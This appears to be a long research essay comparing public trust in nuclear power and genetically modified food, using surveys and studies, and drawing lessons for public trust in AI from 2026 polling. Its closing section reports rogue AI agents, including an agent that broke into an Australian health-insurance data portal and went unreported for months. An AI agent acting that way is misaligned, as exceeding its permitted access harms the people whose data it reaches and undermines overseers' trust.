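For *Why have some people changed their attitudes toward nuclear power* (2014), Siegrist, Sütterlin and Keller interviewed 561 people in Switzerland roughly 15 months before the Fukushima accident and again 20 months after it. People saw somewhat more risk afterwards, but this did not explain why some supporters had become opponents, which was mainly because they now saw less benefit. The Swiss government had decided in the meantime to phase out nuclear power, which may have convinced some people that the country could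 manage without it.

The loss of trust was severe in Japan. Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*, compared national surveys from 2007 and July 2011. The share of Japanese who thought current rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19 to 9 percent. In Britain, the share who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 17 percent in 2010 to 23 percent in August 2011, and concern about nuclear power declined. Each survey questioned different people, and the British researchers switched from interviews at home to an online survey, which could account for some of the change.

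Pidgeon and two colleagues had predicted in 2008 that a major accident would revive Britons' dormant fears. Poortinga and Aoyagi suggest that many Britons instead blamed the earthquake and tsunami, which they did not expect at home. In 2012, official investigators concluded that the disaster was man-made and that the operator, regulators and government had failed to meet basic safety requirements. Those findings came too late to explain the low trust in Japan in July 2011. By then the Japanese had lived through four months of the crisis and, before it, a series of smaller nuclear accidents.

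### The recovery of the 2020s

American support for nuclear power is again close to its highest recorded level. In March 2025, 61 percent of Americans favoured using it for electricity and 35 percent opposed it, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Support was 55 percent in 2023, and its record high was 62 percent in 2010.

In March 2026, Gallup (2026) asked a different question and found that 46 percent of respondents wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, 25 percent wanted less and 26 percent wanted the same. That 46 percent is the highest Gallup has recorded on this question, though more people wanted greater emphasis on solar (66 percent) and wind (55 percent).

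People are still less keen on having a reactor nearby. In the same month, Gallup found that 45 percent favoured building a nuclear plant in their area and 53 percent opposed it. The old gap between men and women remains wide, with 60 percent of men in favour and 31 percent of women. Gallup found more opposition to the AI data centres that reactors might power, with seven in ten Americans against having one in their area.

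These figures don't show that trust in the industry or its regulator has recovered. Support may have risen because people want electricity more or worry more about the climate. In Bisconti Research (2026), Americans were more favourable to nuclear energy than a year earlier but felt less well informed about it, so the rise is unlikely to come from people learning how well the plants are run. The firm notes that support has been highest when worries about energy were high.

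Rankin and colleagues' analysis of one national survey also suggests that the need for energy matters a great deal. The analysis used people's beliefs to predict whether they would accept a reactor within five miles. Fear about safety was the strongest predictor, followed closely by the belief that nuclear power would free America from Arab oil, with a coefficient of 0.22. The belief that the government did a good job of checking safety was a weaker predictor, at 0.13. Support could therefore rise during an energy shortage without the government having done anything to earn it, and fall again when the shortage ended.

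### Telling people that scientists agree

If people deferred to scientists, telling them that most scientists favour nuclear power might be enough to win their support. An experiment published in 2026 tested this with 1,634 Americans recruited online. Researchers asked each participant about one randomly chosen group, which was scientists, supporters of the participant's own party or supporters of the other party. Participants guessed what percentage of the group supported expanding nuclear energy, read the actual figure and guessed again. The figure for scientists was 65 percent.

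People who read about scientists raised their guesses by about nine points more than the others. More conservative readers raised theirs less. But participants who raised their guesses more also tended to have less favourable views of nuclear power and less trust in scientists. The researchers suggest that the message backfired, perhaps because people felt bad about learning how little they knew.

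A more mundane explanation is at least as likely. People who dislike nuclear power probably start by guessing that few scientists support it. The correct figure is 65 percent, so someone who guesses 30 percent is 35 points too low, while an enthusiast who guesses 60 percent is only 5 points too low. The biggest changes will then come from people who disliked nuclear power all along, even if the message didn't change their opinion of it. The researchers also report the opposite, that bigger increases went with more favourable views, but their test compares categories and can't establish the direction of the relationship.

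The experiment had no control group that read no message, and it measured attitudes to nuclear power only afterwards. It therefore shows that people will accept a figure for how many scientists agree, but not whether this changes their willingness to have reactors. The older survey gives some reason to expect a small effect. The belief that experts favoured nuclear power had a coefficient of only 0.06 in that survey, less than half that of the belief that the government checked safety well. People may care more about safety inspections than about how many experts approve of nuclear power.

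### What an AI accident would reveal

*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* uses the 1979 accident to predict how Americans might respond if AI visibly caused significant but not catastrophic damage. According to the paper, the public became much more concerned about nuclear safety after the accident and successfully demanded more regulation. Polls suggest that the public reacted less strongly than this, and its doubts about nuclear power had already been growing before the accident.

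The history of nuclear power suggests that accidents affect public trust largely through what they reveal about the managers. Three Mile Island did no visible harm to anyone's health, but it left most Americans thinking that officials had played down the danger. Decades of leaks at weapons plants gave Nevadans a reason to doubt promises about a different site. After Fukushima, trust in the rules collapsed in Japan, where people depended on the managers who had failed. Britons could suppose that their own managers were better. None of these cases separates the effect of the managers' conduct from that of the physical danger, which was also much greater in Japan than in Britain.

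After an AI accident, people in other countries could less easily blame the failure on foreign managers than after a nuclear accident, because a few companies sell the same AI models around the world. There is also less trust to lose, since most Americans already have little or none in the leaders of AI companies, and a cover-up would only confirm what many of them suspect. But trust can still fall from a low level, as it did in Japan.

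A survey experiment could test whether the lesson from nuclear power applies to AI. Participants would all read about the same AI accident, with the same damage, but researchers would randomly vary whether the company's managers had known about the fault and whether they had warned anyone. The researchers would then ask participants how much they trusted the company and its rivals, and whether they supported independent testing. If the managers' conduct made no difference to the answers, the lesson would not apply.

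## The history of public trust in genetically modified food

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly in the laboratory. No accident with GM food has done visible harm on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. European supermarkets nevertheless turned against it within about three years of its arrival, while Americans went on eating it. The technology was the same in both places, so the difference must come from something else, such as the people in charge of it, the rules, or what each public had recently experienced.

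### Why Europe resisted

In the late 1980s British cattle began dying of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". For years ministers and officials told the public that beef was safe. Then, in March 1996, the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected cattle. The official BSE Inquiry concluded in 2000 that the government had believed the risk was remote and had not lied. It had reassured people because it feared they would overreact. The inquiry judged this campaign of reassurance a mistake that left the public feeling betrayed.

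The first shipments of American GM soya and maize reached Europe later in 1996. *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001) describes what followed. The European Union already required companies to get permission before selling GM products, and officials had hoped this would prevent public opposition. But the EU approved no new GM products after April 1998, and its environment ministers set up a de facto moratorium in June 1999. Large food retailers promised to keep GM ingredients out of at least their own brands.

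*Biotechnology and the European public* reports that in the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, Europeans had become increasingly opposed to GM food by November 1999 but still supported medical and environmental uses of biotechnology. The 2005 survey showed much the same split and no sign that people had turned against technology in general.

The trend since then is less clear. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) describes a significant drop between a 2013 Eurobarometer report, in which 61 percent felt uneasy about GM food, and a 2019 one, in which 27 percent named it as a main concern. These are different questions, and someone can feel uneasy about GM food while worrying more about pesticides, so the figures don't establish a fall.

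A common explanation is that Americans trusted their food regulators more because they had had no comparable scandal. This is plausible, and research on individuals does link distrust of institutions to opposition to GM food, but we can't infer from that research how much of the gap between the two continents comes from trust. Greater knowledge among Americans is an unlikely explanation, since they averaged 60.8 percent on a four-question true-or-false quiz about biotechnology in the 1990s, and guessing would average 50 percent.

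Regulation probably mattered too. Marris and colleagues attribute much of the transatlantic difference to how each government applied the idea that genetic modification is an extension of ordinary breeding, rather than to differences in public perceptions. American shoppers also had few chances to refuse GM food, because it mostly came as unlabelled ingredients. *European and American Views on Genetically Modified Foods*, in The New Atlantis, gives an estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the food eaten in the United States contains GM ingredients.

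Americans were more hostile to GM food than their shopping suggested, and those who told pollsters they objected often had GM maize at home. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) presented survey results in *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* showing that 65 percent of Americans opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, compared with 83 percent of people in Germany and 91 percent in France.

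### Products that helped farmers

The most successful early GM crops gave shoppers nothing they could notice; the soya in a biscuit tasted the same as before. Monsanto designed maize and soya to survive its own herbicide, so farmers could spray whole fields and kill only the weeds. This saved farmers work and let Monsanto sell both the seed and the spray.

An earlier product, the Flavr Savr tomato, offered shoppers the benefit of staying fresh for longer. It went on sale in the United States in May 1994. According to the Sentience Institute, its maker put a label on the wrapper, supplied brochures about the genetic engineering and printed a telephone number for questions, and the tomato remained in demand despite protests. This was only one product, and some buyers may just have been curious, but it shows that openness about genetic modification did not automatically put people off.

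The lack of benefits to consumers can't by itself explain why Europe and America diverged, because crops that mainly benefited farmers dominated in both places. But it may have made European distrust more costly to the industry. A shopper who doubts a regulator might still take a medicine she needs, but she can leave genetically modified biscuits on the shelf without losing anything.

People in rich countries still seem to see less need for new farming technology than for new medicine. Seed World's *New Report Highlights Trust Gap in Agricultural Innovation* (2026) describes a 2025 survey of more than 13,000 people in 13 countries that found less enthusiasm for agricultural technologies than for health ones. Bayer, one of the sponsors, sells GM seed and so benefits from the suggestion that people don't feel the urgency of food security. But participants in European focus groups had said something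 similar 25 years earlier. One joked that if tomatoes were threatened with extinction, people would agree to try modifying them.

### The gap between scientists and the public

A Pew Research Center report of January 2015 found that 88 percent of the members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of American adults. The 51-point gap was the largest on any issue in the report, including climate change and evolution. The association's members work in many fields, so most of the 88 percent were presumably relying on other scientists too.

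Pew's later surveys of the public used different questions. In 2016, more than a third of Americans said GM food was worse for health than other food, as did half of those who had heard a lot about GM food. In a survey of 20 countries and territories that Pew published in 2020, a median of 48 percent called GM food unsafe, 13 percent called it safe, and 37 percent said they didn't know enough to judge. The last figure is a reason to interpret the 2015 gap cautiously, since many people who don't call GM food safe may have no opinion about it.

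### What strong opponents know

If scientists overwhelmingly think a food is safe and the public doesn't, one explanation is that the public knows less science. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach et al., 2019) gives the best-known evidence for a version of this. Fernbach and colleagues asked 501 American adults to rate on seven-point scales how strongly they opposed GM food and how concerned they were about it, then how well they understood it. Participants also took a 15-item science quiz with statements such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", scoring from −3 to 3 on each item depending on whether they were right and how sure they were.

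Stronger opponents of genetically modified food scored lower on the quiz but rated their own understanding higher. With each extra point of opposition, quiz scores were 1.35 points lower on average and self-rated understanding was 0.26 points higher. Between the mildest and the most extreme opinion, the difference was about 8 points on the quiz, which was scored from −45 to 45, and about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale of understanding. Among the most extreme opponents, those who knew less tended to think they understood more.

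The relationship is weaker than the headline makes it sound. Based on the paper's test statistics, quiz scores account for only about 4 percent of the variance in opposition, and self-rated understanding for about 9 percent. About 91 percent of participants reported at least a little opposition, including many who did well on the quiz, so ignorance of science can hardly be the main reason for it.

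Results from other countries are similar but weaker. In a second study of 1,559 people, strong opponents rated their knowledge higher in the United States, France and Germany, but they scored significantly lower on a genetics quiz only in the United States. Fernbach and colleagues also analyzed the 2005 Eurobarometer and found that opponents knew significantly less in 20 of 25 countries. The correlation between opposition and knowledge was −0.16 in France and −0.18 in Germany, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variance.

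The finding about overconfidence is also disputed. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who felt they knew more were more likely to call GM food safe. *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* could reconcile the two results, since confidence may go with strong views either for or against. Fernbach and colleagues' data fit this explanation, because self-rated understanding also rose slightly among the people least opposed to GM food. A study's result could then depend on how many confident opponents and confident supporters it recruits.

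Fernbach and colleagues acknowledge that education sometimes backfires and that there is little evidence it meaningfully changes attitudes to GM food, although teaching people some genetics should reduce opposition if ignorance causes it. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that people may first need to discover how little they understand, but they did not test this.

### What the focus groups knew

Brian Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian sheep farmers after Chernobyl, thought officials were asking about the wrong kind of knowledge. He, Claire Marris and their colleagues ran 55 focus groups with 432 people in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between September 1998 and October 1999. They chose groups they expected to disagree, including churchgoers, unemployed people, parents of young children, rural residents and people with scientific training. Except in Germany, recruiters said only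 that the discussions were about changes in food, so that people would not read up on GM crops or stay away because the subject sounded too technical.

The similarity between the groups surprised the researchers. Most participants readily admitted that they knew little about genetics, and those with scientific training generally did not understand genetic modification any more accurately. But few of the participants' worries depended on mistakes about genes. They wanted to know who needed these products, who would profit, who had decided to sell them, why nobody had told shoppers, and who would pay if something went wrong.

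To answer these questions, people drew on what they knew about institutions, expecting inspectors to be short of money and some businesses to cheat. They also drew on everyday knowledge of nature, such as the fact that bees fly from field to field. Some of their questions were about harms that early official risk assessments had left out. When a moderator showed them a typical regulator's statement that there was no scientific evidence of harm, they objected that this is not the same as evidence of no harm. They distrusted officials' habit of talking as though nothing were uncertain, but they did not demand zero risk.

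Participants saw medicine differently, only partly because it could save their lives. In their view, doctors explain side effects, patients can refuse treatment, and someone monitors drugs for problems after they go on sale. They thought GM food had none of these safeguards. The researchers point out that participants idealised medicine, but the comparison shows which safeguards they cared about. Their attitude resembles critical trust, since they were willing to rely on experts who admitted risks and let others check for them.

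Participants in the groups also brought up BSE constantly, but as an example of how institutions normally behave, alongside polluted water, contaminated drinks and pesticides. Marris and colleagues conclude that it is a myth that people trusted regulators until BSE. This goes further than their evidence allows, because they held all the groups after 1996, and people who have been let down may remember having been suspicious all along. BSE may have created distrust in some people and given others a vivid example of what they already believed.

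The focus groups were not representative samples, and participants tended to become more hostile to GM crops as they talked, so the discussion itself may have caused some of the hostility. The researchers had also listed past experience of untrustworthy institutions as a possible influence before they began. People asked to explain a vague unease may look for a respectable reason, such as BSE. However, more recent groups raised similar worries about genome editing in farmed animals. *Attitudes towards Genome Editing in Farmed Animals* describes discussions with 70 people in four European countries, and Faunalytics' *What The Public Thinks About Genome Editing In Farmed Animals* lists among their concerns that international companies would benefit instead of local farmers and that governments would force the technology on people.

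### Where the two explanations conflict

The findings differ most on whether opponents recognize their own ignorance. Fernbach and colleagues' strongest opponents claimed to understand GM food well, while the focus group participants were humble about their understanding. Much of this difference may come from who took part, since the focus groups contained mostly ambivalent people and Fernbach's striking result concerns the extreme end of the scale. People could also mean different things by "understand". Someone who has read a great deal about Monsanto's business practices may sincerely claim to understand GM food and still be wrong about basic science, such as facts about electrons.

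They also disagree about whether knowledge and attitudes have a linear relation. Marris and colleagues wrote that careful analyses of the Eurobarometer found none, whereas Fernbach and colleagues found one in most of the 25 countries in the 2005 data. The later result is hard to dismiss, so the claim of no relation is probably too strong. But the correlation explains only 3 percent of the variance, so distrust of institutions could still explain much of the rest.

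Fernbach and colleagues did not ask participants what they knew about the record of food regulators, and Marris and colleagues did not test participants' knowledge of science. The evidence for the institutional explanation is therefore mostly what people say about their own reasons, which is weaker than a measured relationship. But unlike the ignorance explanation, the institutional explanation accounts for the contrast people drew between medicine and food. The genetics is much the same in both, so a person who knows none of it has no more reason to accept GM insulin than GM soya.

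### Opponents who say no benefit would change their minds

Some opponents of genetically modified food may not care what regulators do. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, surveyed Americans in the summer of 2013 about genetically engineering plants and animals. Of the 803 who gave usable answers, 515 (64 percent) were opposed. Most of the opponents, 366 people (71 percent of opponents and 46 percent of all respondents), also agreed that it "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks".

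These "absolutists" were also more disgusted than other opponents by stories of people eating GM food. Scott and colleagues concluded that many opponents follow a moral rule, like the rule against selling human organs, and that arguments about risks and benefits will not change their minds.

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that absolutists do consider consequences. Perceived risk predicted the wish to restrict GM food better among absolutists (a coefficient of 0.56) than among other opponents (0.41). If absolutists ignored consequences, that relationship should have been weak. Disgust had almost no predictive power among absolutists once risk and anger were held fixed. Gray and Schein compare the survey question to asking whether child prostitution should be banned however great its benefits. They argue that everyone says yes because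 of the harm to children and because nobody can take the imagined benefits seriously.

This doesn't settle the matter, since someone who finds GM food repellent may call it risky for that reason. Inbar, Scott and Rozin called the criticism *Theoretically and Statistically Faulty* in the title of their 2016 reply.

A more damaging objection is that people misread the question. Edward Royzman and colleagues ran five studies for *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* and found that most apparent absolutists did not understand the question or could not validly answer it. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who couldn't answer it as intended, absolutism fell to nearly zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

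*Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food* (Inbar, Scott and Rozin, 2025), a later study by the original researchers, found even more absolutists elsewhere. It surveyed 1,599 people and classed 81 percent of American opponents, 87 percent of German ones and 93 percent of French ones as insensitive to consequences. These people were less willing to eat GM food than other opponents and more willing to campaign against it. The survey answer used to class them therefore identifies people with strong views, but it does not show whether they would keep those views if they really believed the food was safe.

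The 46 percent is best treated as an upper limit on rejection. The true figure is probably much lower. It may not be zero, though, because screening out people who can't accept the premise of a safe GM food may also remove some who think GM food is wrong in itself. The question works especially poorly for distrustful people. Dipa, who wants AI companies to submit to independent tests, might well agree with a ban "no matter how minor the risks" because, in her experience, people who call risks minor are usually selling something. A pollster would then count her with Walter, who would refuse the technology even if she had run the tests herself.

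### Vermont's labels

*Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* reports polls from 2013 to 2015 in which 89 to 93 percent of Americans supported labels on GM food. Opponents of labelling feared that a compulsory label would look like a warning and frighten people about food that scientists considered safe. Participants in the European focus groups, however, wanted labels partly to avoid GM food, but also to boycott companies, to trace any harm and to show that the promoters had nothing to hide.

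In July 2016, Vermont became the only state to put a general labelling requirement for GM food into effect. In *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food* (2018), Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk used more than 7,800 survey responses to compare the change in opposition to GM food in Vermont with the change in the rest of the country. If opposition fell by 8 points in Vermont and rose by 2 elsewhere, for example, the estimated effect of the labels would be a 10-point fall. This method removes the influence of anything that affected the whole country equally, such as national news about food.

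In one study, Vermont's labels on genetically modified food reduced opposition to it by an estimated 19 percent. This is good evidence that disclosure can reduce opposition, and strong evidence against the prediction that labels would cause alarm. People may have felt more in control, or they may have noticed the label on familiar food that had never harmed them. The study doesn't show which. It also covers only one small state, so anything else that changed opinion in Vermont alone at the time would distort the estimate. Congress overrode Vermont's law within weeks, so the labels had little time to become routine. The national standard announced in December 2018 lets companies use a code that shoppers must scan with a phone, which may reassure people less.

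Labels don't always change what people choose. In *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, students picked much the same foods whether or not a label mentioned genetic modification, even if they noticed the label and thought GM food was dangerous. Perhaps many people care more about being able to refuse GM food than about actually avoiding it.

### Who benefits from AI and who can refuse it

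One possible lesson of the GM dispute for AI is that people care who benefits from a technology and whether they can opt out of it. The point about benefits fits only some attitudes to AI. A chatbot is more like the Flavr Savr tomato than herbicide-resistant soya, because it gives its users a benefit they can notice. But useful products may not reduce the demand for oversight, since expecting to benefit from AI was a poor predictor of wanting it regulated in O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' survey.

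The lesson applies better to data centres. Most of the Americans Gallup polled opposed having one in their area. Residents would bear the noise and the demand for power, and couldn't opt out, while the benefits would go to users and companies everywhere. Many of the opponents would also object to other large buildings, though.

Opting out is harder with AI than with food. A shopper who reads a label can buy a different product, but a job applicant who learns that a program ranked her application has no such choice unless the employer will also let a person read it. Nobody can opt out of the consequences if a model helps someone make a weapon. Vermont's labels gave people information they could act on, and an AI label that gives only information might calm people much less.

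## Polls on whom people trust about AI

When nuclear power and genetically modified food were new, pollsters mostly asked whether people favoured them or thought them safe, and researchers had to guess from the answers whom people trusted. In 2026, American pollsters asked more directly about trust in the people behind AI. Most Americans distrust AI companies and want someone to check their work, but most also doubt that the government can regulate AI well.

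### The companies and their motives

In the Quinnipiac University Poll of 30 September 2026, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (29 percent had "not so much" and 45 percent had none at all). Another 21 percent had some trust, and 3 percent had a lot.

Pew Research Center (2026) asked a broader question and found less distrust. It asked 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59 percent had not too much or none. The wording could well explain the 15-point difference, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Companies that use AI include hospitals, banks and perhaps the respondent's own employer, while "the leaders of AI companies" suggests a few famous executives. Pew also let people say they were not sure, which 6 percent did. The two figures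 are therefore not evidence that trust fell between February and September.

Social trust depends on what people think those in charge are trying to do. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults why they thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI (margin of error 2.7 points). It found that 78 percent thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71 percent thought the companies were trying to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent thought they were trying to make tasks easier. At least 49 percent must have believed the companies wanted both power and scientific advances (78 + 71 − 100). Someone who believes both might trust a company to build a tool for finding tumours, but not to decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

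People also want a human check on AI, even when they assume the AI is more accurate. In a March poll, Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81 percent would want to rely on both, 14 percent on the human alone and 3 percent on the AI alone. One of the professors who worked on the poll took this as a sign of distrust in AI, but it looks at least as much like critical trust, since most respondents would use the tool and have a person check it.

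Fewer people want AI involved in judging them. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 34 percent would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final decision, and that 76 percent think employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. Patients in Quinnipiac's hypothetical hospital had proof of accuracy and were scanned for their own benefit, whereas job applicants have no assurance that the AI is accurate or used for their benefit.

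### Wanting regulation from a government they doubt

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent were opposed. 91 percent said it was important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. The question about standards is better evidence because it mentioned a drawback, while "guardrails" is a vague, positive-sounding word.

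Other pollsters also found majorities for regulation. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) describes a survey of 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March. Of these, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Only 17 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42 percent expected a negative one. Pessimists were more likely to favour regulation, but 43 percent of the small group who expected a *very* positive effect also said the government had done too little. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. The institute is an advocacy organisation and could have worded the alternatives to favour its preferred policy, so this adds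 little to the Quinnipiac result.

In Pew's February survey, though, 67 percent of respondents had not too much or no confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Only 5 percent had a great deal or quite a bit. Confidence in the government was thus slightly lower than confidence in companies. People can want a regulator and still expect the present one to do the job badly, so a new law would reassure them only if they trusted whoever enforced it.

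A survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that has called for a pause in AI development, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. The answers give some idea of whom Americans might believe. The top three were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. Americans may think the government should regulate AI even if they distrust its competence.

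Confidence in the government also depends heavily on party. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the February survey with one from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The table shows the percentage with not too much or no confidence. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | All, 2024 | All, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
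|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 62 | 67 | 70 | 61 | 54 | 74 |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59 | 59 | 60 | 53 | 59 | 65 |

The national figure for the government rose by 5 points, but it rose by 20 among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. The national figure for companies did not change, because the two parties moved by similar amounts in opposite directions. The government figures probably changed because Donald Trump had replaced Biden, and people have more confidence in a government run by their own side. The changes within each party on companies are harder to explain. People may have come to see the companies as allied with the administration, but Pew's figures can't confirm that.

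A question about "the U.S. government" partly measures what people think of the president. A 2024 finding that people with confidence in the government wanted less regulation might not hold in 2026, because those with confidence in it would then be mostly Republicans.

Neither party has won much trust on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research conducted from 24 to 28 September. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling the issue.

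Annenberg suggests that AI regulation is less polarised than other subjects, though the gap between the parties can still be wide. It asked whether Kamala Harris, whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have handled eight policy areas better than he had. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but naming two rival candidates invites partisan answers. When Annenberg simply asked whether the government had done too little, majorities of both parties said yes, with 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans agreeing, a gap of 24 points.

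### Why AI scientists score badly

Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared views of the three groups in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, using a national panel surveyed between 2023 and 2025. They measured perceived credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct errors, and benefit to society. AI scientists had the worst overall score, and the difference came from one part of prudence, the perception that AI science is causing unintended consequences.

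So the public's particular complaint about AI scientists concerns their prudence rather than their knowledge or honesty. Someone could believe everything an AI scientist says about how a model works and still doubt that she would stop in time if it became dangerous. That doubt should weaken her reassurances more than her warnings, since only a reassurance such as "we have this under control" is a claim about her own prudence.

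The comparison with climate scientists is a little unfair. Climate scientists study warming, whereas AI scientists build the technology people are worried about, so AI scientists were always likely to be rated worse on a question about causing unintended consequences. Nuclear engineers or the plant scientists who developed genetically modified crops would make a better comparison.

Unfamiliarity does not seem to explain negative views of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, a summary of the paper, reports that Americans' opinion of AI scientists and their work showed no significant improvement between 2024 and 2025, although people were coming across AI more often in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that attitudes worsened while familiarity rose.

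Political ideology and people's choice of media predicted views of climate science substantially better than views of AI. Kahan's hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians apparently had not yet divided over AI scientists as they had over climate scientists. Walter told Annenberg that AI had not become political in the United States, "at least not yet". The later Pew figures concern the government and companies, so they don't refute him, but they show how quickly partisans can change their minds about an institution.

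Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, found the same worry about side effects in a University of Wisconsin survey of 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. About 70 percent agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended consequences, and 52 percent expected valuable ones. Democrats and Republicans rated the risk to society almost equally, with 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans giving AI one of the two highest ratings, but they differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

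Eom and colleagues also sorted people by how far they accept the authority of science, a measure that combines trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. Support for AI research was 75 percent in the highest group and 50 percent in the lowest. The measure itself produces some of this gap, because people who think science and technology are beneficial will tend to support more of it. But the groups hardly differed in how dangerous they considered AI, with 48 percent of the highest group and 53 percent of the lowest giving it one of the top two risk ratings. If deferring to science made people complacent about AI, the difference in risk ratings should have been much larger.

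### Insiders expect more than the public does

People who work on AI are far more hopeful about it than the public. In 2024, Pew surveyed American adults and, separately, about 1,000 AI experts, whom it found mainly among speakers and authors at AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The public was no more hopeful in February 2026, when 16 percent of Pew's respondents expected a positive effect on society and 40 percent expected a negative one.

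The same experts were nearly as doubtful as the public about the institutions in charge of AI. Among experts, 55 percent had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59 percent of the public. For the government's ability to regulate AI, the figures were 53 and 62 percent. It is therefore hard to attribute public distrust to ignorance, since most people who know the field well share it, even though they like the technology much more. Conference speakers are not a random sample of AI researchers, and many of the most powerful models come from companies that publish little, but any resulting bias would have to be very large to reverse the result.

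A second gap concerns how capable AI will become. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its staff and the American public in August 2026 for *The AI expectations gap*. Ninety-one percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Some of this gap reflects who works at Anthropic, since people who doubt that AI will become very capable are unlikely to take a job there.

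An engineer who thinks a model will soon make great discoveries may also think it could soon do great damage. The gap in expectations could therefore make insiders the ones who warn of the danger, unlike in the disputes over nuclear power and genetically modified food.

### Distrusted executives and a public that agrees with them

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Most of the public wanted a slower pace too. In the AP-NORC poll later that month, 64 percent of respondents said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent).

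The public already held this opinion in February, seven months before Amodei's call for a slowdown, when Pew found that 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly. There is no sign that the call turned people against the idea, although three-quarters of them had little or no trust in the executives making it. Most Republicans also said the pace was too fast while a Republican president was resisting a slowdown. Americans seem to have formed their views on this question without deferring much to the executives or the president.

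They may still disagree with the executives about why AI should slow down and who should see to it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38 percent of them very concerned and 35 percent somewhat. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so autonomously. (The 73 percent is a measure of concern about what AI "could potentially" do. It does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect extinction.)

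The executives' motives are also in dispute. When Amodei proposed legislation in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The 78 percent who told CBS News that AI companies want more power might find that charge believable. They could agree with Amodei about the pace but ask for independent standards because they suspect he wants to write the rules.

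### Whether the year's incidents changed opinion

Quinnipiac's September poll came after warnings about rogue AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves and had sometimes done things nobody wanted. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an agent that broke into an Australian health-insurance data portal in June. The government did not learn of it until September. The direct effects were minor, but the history of nuclear power suggests that such a long silence after an accident would damage trust.

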